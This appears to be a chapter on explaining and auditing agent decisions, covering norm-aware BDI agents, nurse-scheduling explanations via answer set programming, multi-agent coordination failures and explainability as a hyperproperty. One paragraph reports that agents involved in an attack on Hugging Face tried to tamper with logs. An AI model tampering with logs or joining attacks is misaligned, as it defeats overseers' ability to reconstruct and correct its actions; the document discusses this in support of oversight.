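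Norms give the recipient of an explanation a standard to judge it by. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2019) draws on research about human institutions, which divides accountability into three phases. An agent gives an account of what it did, the other party questions it, and that party then reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction. Accountability requires that somebody have the right to demand answers, so publishing information isn't enough.

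Cranefield and colleagues conclude that an accountable agent must know what others expect of it and store enough about its reasoning to answer questions later. It must also be able to argue about its beliefs, plans and norms, and change them if it loses the argument. If its actions affect people, it should also consider their values. Their preliminary formal model covers only the ability to answer questions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) still describes accountability as hard to define.

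When the question is about a norm, a useful account says which norm applied, whether the agent complied and, if it didn't, what outweighed the norm. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, show how a BDI program can contain all three. In their example, an agent has to get to work, and passengers on public transport must have a ticket or pay a fine. They turn the norm into a goal with three plans:

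```
ticketNorm
|- if passenger: do nothing       [fine, loss of reputation]
|- if passenger: buy a ticket     [ticket price, public good]
|- if not passenger: do nothing
```

The first plan breaks the norm by travelling without a ticket, the second complies by buying one, and the third is for agents the norm doesn't apply to. The ticket costs 1, and the expected fine, which accounts for the chance of getting caught, is 1.5. Before comparing them, the agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how it feels about spending money on the public good. An agent with a factor of 0.5 counts the ticket as 0.5 and buys it, while an agent with a factor of 2 counts it as 2 and travels without one.

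The second agent could explain its action by saying, "The ticket rule applied to me because I was a passenger. I broke it because the ticket counted as 2 and the expected fine as 1.5." The paper doesn't describe a component that generates such explanations, but an explainer could build them from the plan's context condition, the plan the agent selected and the comparison it used to choose.

An agent without the norm would also travel without a ticket, but it could explain only that it was going to work. The difference matters to an overseer because an expected fine above 2 would be enough to change the behaviour of the agent with the norm, while the agent without it would need to be given the norm.

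The published preferences compare only speed and cost, so the agent's loss of reputation has no effect on its choice. An explainer that just listed the annotations would wrongly suggest that the agent had weighed that loss. A norm can also influence an action that it doesn't regulate. If the agent drives to work because the ticket makes the train too expensive, a full answer to "why did you drive?" has to mention the ticket rule, even though the agent never became a passenger.

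### Solving the nurses' schedule again

In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) generate explanations from norms, which they call policies. They use answer set programming, in which the programmer writes rules describing what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver finds solutions that satisfy them. Some rules cannot be broken, while breaking others adds penalty points, and the solver looks for the solution with the lowest total.

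The agent schedules nurses under 20 policies. Two general policies forbid it to understaff a shift and normally require it to give nurses consecutive days off. The other 18 are individual nurses' preferences. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, and the penalty for any other violation is 3 points.

When the user asks why nurse Zelda had 3 February 2024 off, the program works out an answer in three steps:

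1. It adds a rule that Zelda can't have that day off.
2. It solves the schedule again.
3. It reports the policies that the new schedule breaks. Here, the agent would have broken its policy of starting Zelda's days off on a Saturday.

Anyone with the program and its inputs can check the explanation by repeating these steps. Reporting every violation in the new schedule works here because the original schedule seems to have none. If the original did have violations, the program would need to leave out any that occur in both schedules, because those can't be a reason.

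A second question, about why Howard wasn't on the day shift on 8 February, shows the limits of the method. The solver can't finish the search, so the program stops it after five seconds and takes the latest schedule found. In that schedule, a nurse called Yanni works a night shift instead of the day shift she prefers. The program answers that "all possible schedules would violate policies", but an unfinished search can't establish that. It also says that other schedules might violate different policies. A more accurate answer would be that it found no schedule without violations in the time available.

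Solving the schedule again can also reveal a problem with the penalties. Merhout and Inclezan set a higher penalty for understaffing than for overriding a preference because understaffing threatens the hospital's operations. But leaving a shift one nurse short adds 6 penalty points, while overriding three preferences adds 9, so the solver would leave the shift short. A manager who made the program fill the shift and solve again would see that the new schedule overrides three preferences, and could raise the penalty for understaffing.

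Twelve people read the explanations about Zelda and Howard. Nine understood each explanation at first reading, but three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule and five about Howard's. The survey didn't test whether the explanations helped people notice bad schedules, which appropriate trust would require.

### Three true answers and no coffee

An overseer can check every agent's explanation and still not know why the agents together produced a bad result. Suppose Ann's agent keeps track of her coffee pods, and Jo's agent and Sam's agent both want one:

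| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Jo's agent asks whether there is a pod |
| 10:01 | Ann's agent finds one and says yes |
| 10:02 | Sam's agent asks whether there is a pod |
| 10:03 | Ann's agent finds the same pod and says yes |
| 10:06 | Sam's agent takes the pod |
| 10:08 | Jo's agent arrives and finds none |

Jo's agent and Sam's agent can each explain that they went to the office because Ann's agent had said there was a pod. Ann's agent can explain that it said so because there was one. All three explanations are faithful, but none explains why two agents walked to the same pod.

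The missing reason is that Ann's agent doesn't reserve a pod for an agent that has asked about it. To find this, somebody has to combine the logs and establish three things:

- **Message order.** Ann's agent gave its second answer before anyone had collected the pod. The clocks on different machines may disagree, but a reply always comes after its question, so linking the two recovers much of the order.
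- **Dependencies.** Jo's agent believed there was a pod because of a message, and nothing updated that belief when Sam's agent took the pod.
- **Shared resources.** Both answers were about the same pod. If each log says only "pod available", the overseer can't be sure of that.

Testing the agents one at a time may not be enough either. If a third agent had also been on its way to the pod, it might have taken the pod once Sam's agent was removed, so the overseer would have to remove both rivals at once. Debrief had the same difficulty when there were two sufficient reasons.

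The account also has to reach whoever can use it. Baldoni and colleagues (2019) point out that the agent that detects a problem may not be the one that can deal with it. Jo's agent finds the empty box, but only Ann's agent, or its programmer, can introduce reservations.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research faced a much larger version of this task in August 2026, when they examined how about 1,200 OpenAI agents had behaved during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Because these were language-model agents, not symbolic ones, the investigators couldn't look up goals and plans and had to reconstruct motives and cooperation from messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had also tried to tamper with logs, which is a good reason to keep such records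 where agents can't change them.

### Explainability as a property to check

Before anything goes wrong, a designer could check whether each agent will have the information it needs for an explanation. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) develops a logic for stating such requirements. A hyperproperty can be checked only by comparing several possible runs of a system. Explainability is a hyperproperty because what an agent knows depends on which other runs would have looked the same to it.

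Their example is a simplified hiring system. In each round, an applicant applies with a job type and a gender, while a recruiter independently chooses a preferred value for each. The applicant gets an offer if both match. One version of the system shows the applicant the recruiter's preferences afterwards, and the other keeps them hidden. The main requirement is:

```
□ ( ¬offer → ⋁ K_a ( (α ∧ β) ◇→_a offer ) )

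□       at every point in the run
⋁       for at least one pair of the applicant's attributes α and β
K_a     the applicant knows that
◇→_a    if the first part had been true, the second
        could have been true as well
```

In words, whenever the applicant has no offer, there is a particular pair of attributes that the applicant knows would have led to one.

Suppose a woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. If she sees the recruiter's preferences afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. If they stay hidden, she can't rule out that the recruiter wanted a woman for accounting, because she would have seen the same things. No single alternative succeeds in every run that fits her observations, so the requirement fails. She knows only that she should have done something differently, which Finkbeiner and Siber treat as a weaker kind of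 explainability.

Designers need to write such a requirement carefully. The model begins in a state where nobody has applied and no offer is possible. Read strictly, the formula also covers this initial state, so even the explainable system fails the requirement unless the designer exempts that state.

Passing the check doesn't make the system fair or give the applicant more control. She sees the preferences too late to use them in that round, and the system can reject her for being a woman and still pass if she can tell that this was the reason. Finkbeiner and Siber can exclude explanations that depend on changing her gender, since she can't act on them. The same system then fails the requirement for the applicant, although the recruiter can still explain the decision.

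A similar requirement for Ann's coffee pods could be that whenever an agent finds no pod, it must know something it could have done to get one. Jo's agent currently can't tell whether walking faster would have helped, because it doesn't know when the pod was taken. A designer who checked this requirement would discover the problem before anyone missed out on coffee, and could then make Ann's agent announce each pod it collects.

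Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can check any requirement in their logic on a system with finitely many states. The computing resources their method needs grow extremely fast as a formula nests more statements about knowledge and alternatives, though the requirements they propose have little nesting. They haven't yet built a practical tool. The check also needs a model of the whole system, which is hard to obtain when the agents belong to different organisations.

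### What an explanation gives away

Requiring one agent to know something can conflict with another agent's privacy. The rejected applicant can know which attributes would have succeeded only if she learns exactly what the recruiter wanted in that round. Finkbeiner and Siber have proposed a method for analysing this trade-off, using an extended version of their logic.

Explanations of the nurses' schedule can also reveal one nurse's preferences to another. Howard asked about his own shift and learned that Yanni prefers days. The solver chose arbitrarily whose preference to override, so the explanation might as easily have revealed someone else's. The program could report only that the change would override "another nurse's preference", but Howard would then find the explanation harder to check.

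Disclosure can also change how others behave. Howard has no recorded preferences and works a mixture of early, evening and night shifts. He might reasonably conclude from the explanation that he should state some preferences. That may be fair to him, but if every nurse did the same, the solver would have more preferences to balance against staffing needs. Similarly, an agent that explains why it travelled without a ticket reveals how likely it thinks inspection is. This helps the transport operator set the fine, but it also helps other agents decide whether to buy tickets.

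These drawbacks are a good reason to vary how much detail each recipient gets. Cranefield and colleagues' definition allows for this, because an accountable agent answers to a specific party within an agreed scope. In the staff card example, the calendar could sign a statement that the owner needs the card at ten, without naming the visitor. That would be enough for the coffee agent to judge the refusal.

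When a shorter statement isn't enough, an independent auditor could read the full logs, rerun the decision and tell the recipient only whether the stated reason holds. Howard would learn that his schedule respected a real preference without learning whose it was. But he would have to trust the auditor instead of the scheduling agent, and the auditor's logs would also need protection. The extra trust and security are easier to justify when an agent schedules hospital staff than when it gets someone a cup of coffee.
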